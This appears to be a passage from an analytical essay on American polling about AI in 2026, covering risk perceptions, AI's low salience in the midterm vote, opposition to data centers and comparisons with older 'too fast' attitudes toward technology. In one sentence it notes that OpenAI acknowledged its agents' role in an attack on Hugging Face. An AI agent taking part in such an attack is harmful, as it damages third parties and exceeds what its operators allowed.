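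The poll also listed possible consequences of AI's growth. Large majorities saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) and of many jobs disappearing (65%), and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. By comparison, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. These answers suggest that people's unease rests partly on specific concerns, although respondents might not have thought of these dangers without the list.

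None of these questions was about speed. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Even if everyone who called AI extremely bad for society were among them, that group would make up only about a quarter of the 64%. The rest hold the view less firmly, or at least have a less extreme opinion of AI.

### Weight in people's votes

Another measure of firmness is salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they think or vote. Someone can be sure that AI is moving too fast and never consider it when voting. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, several pollsters measured AI's salience, and the results depended heavily on the method.

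The hardest test is a question with no list of answers. In July, Pew Research Center asked registered voters to name the one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress in their district talk about. Economic issues came first with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform (9%) and immigration (7%). Fewer than 4% named AI. The survey ended on 12 July, before OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack and company leaders called for a slowdown, so more voters might have named AI in the autumn.

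Many more people call AI important when they rate it on a list, because they can rate other issues as important too. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, so the average respondent chose more than three of those five.

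| Poll, 2026 | What respondents did | AI or data centers | Economy or living costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, July | Named one issue without a list | Under 4% (AI) | 29% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Rated issues "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data centers) | 50% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Picked issues among the most important to their vote | 35% (AI) | 85% |
| AP-NORC, before the midterms | Set high priorities for Congress | About 40% (AI laws) | About 80% |
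| Pew, published 8 October | Rated issues "very important" to their vote | 44% (AI) | 84% |

The economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest among the 11 issues in Gallup's poll (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Data centers ranked near the bottom, one point above climate change, which was lowest at 29% (UA.News, *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*). That difference is within the poll's margin of error of about 4 points.

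The demand for new laws is somewhat easier to compare with other political causes. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports that about four in ten registered voters wanted AI regulation to be a high priority for Congress, roughly as many as wanted an investigation of the Trump administration to be one. About half gave high priority to reducing the budget deficit, and about three in ten to ending military aid to Israel. AI regulation was a middling concern, well behind prices and the war.

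The importance voters place on AI also differs by party. According to Hartig, 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans. The gap is about as wide as the one AP-NORC found between the parties on the pace of AI development. Republicans who think AI is moving too fast may be less likely to act on that view than Democrats who agree, though the published figures don't show how people who gave that answer rated AI's importance to their vote.

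Surveys of people who voted show a similar pattern. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about 6 in 10 said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). So at least a third of voters expected harm from AI but did not treat it as crucial. When asked to choose the country's single most important issue, about 4 in 10 picked the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

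Data centers had more influence. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The combined 56% matches the "over half" in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), so both networks may have been reporting the same question. In the NBC poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

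Voters also acted on this view. Where data centers were on the ballot, people voted overwhelmingly for resolutions to halt construction, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. A vote is better evidence of commitment than a poll answer. But party loyalty was often stronger. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. A vote against a local data center could also reflect anger about electricity prices, water or tax breaks rather than a view on how fast AI should develop.

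Most people probably have lasting views on many subjects that never decide their vote, so low salience doesn't make an opinion unstable. But because AI has low salience, few politicians have had to defend faster AI development to voters who cared mainly about that issue, and public opinion hasn't been tested by a long campaign against slowing down. In YouGov's April 2023 experiment, adding the critics' case barely changed support for a pause. This is a mild sign that support could withstand such a campaign, though a sentence in a questionnaire is much weaker than months of advertising.

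### Whether people say this about every new technology

If people always think new things arrive too fast, majority support for slowing AI may be weak evidence of what they think about AI in particular. Since at least the 1980s, surveys for the National Science Foundation and later the General Social Survey, a long-running national interview study, have asked Americans whether they agree that "science makes our way of life change too fast". About four in ten agreed around 2000, and about half did in the 2010s, before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the public relations company Edelman found that about six in ten people across more than 20 countries thought technology was changing too fast.

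Pew's 63% for AI is only a little above Edelman's figure, so a sceptic could say that pollsters are measuring an old complaint, now applied to AI. This would also explain why different pollsters keep finding similar majorities, since an attitude that has lasted for decades is unlikely to disappear between surveys, even if the people who hold it give AI little thought.

The comparison needs adjusting because the older questions had people agree or disagree with a statement. Someone who thinks the pace of AI is about right would presumably disagree that it is too fast, so Pew's 19% in the middle belong on the "disagree" side. The 16% who weren't sure are harder to place. If they count as not agreeing, 63% think AI is moving too fast, and if they are left out, 75% do. That is 13 to 25 points above the figure for science and roughly 2 to 14 above the figure for technology in general. People's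 tendency to agree with survey statements probably raised the older figures by a few points, and correcting for it would widen both gaps slightly.

How far AI exceeds the baseline therefore depends on which baseline is used. "Science" includes vaccines and astronomy, so it is probably too low a baseline. "Technology" is closer, but Edelman's figure averages many countries, and Americans might differ. By 2020 some people may also have had AI in mind when they thought about technology.

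Other evidence suggests that something specific to AI is involved. Over several decades, about seven in ten Americans have said that the benefits of scientific research outweigh its harms, even though many of them also thought that science changed life too fast. By contrast, 57% say that AI itself is bad for society. Concern about AI also rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, too quickly to be explained by people's general attitude to new things, which doesn't usually change that fast.

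Guskin reports that in the October poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. This also suggests that the wariness is not a general dislike of novelty, which should be strongest among older people because they have had longer to get used to life without the new thing. Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more likely to say AI development is moving "too fast".

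A pollster could directly measure how much of the "too fast" majority is specific to AI by asking random halves of one sample the same question about pace, one half about AI and the other about something like gene editing or driverless cars. If 60% said "too fast" about both, the majority on AI would mostly reflect how people feel about new technology. If 60% said it about AI but only 40% about gene editing, at least 20 points of the majority would be about AI itself or the companies building it.
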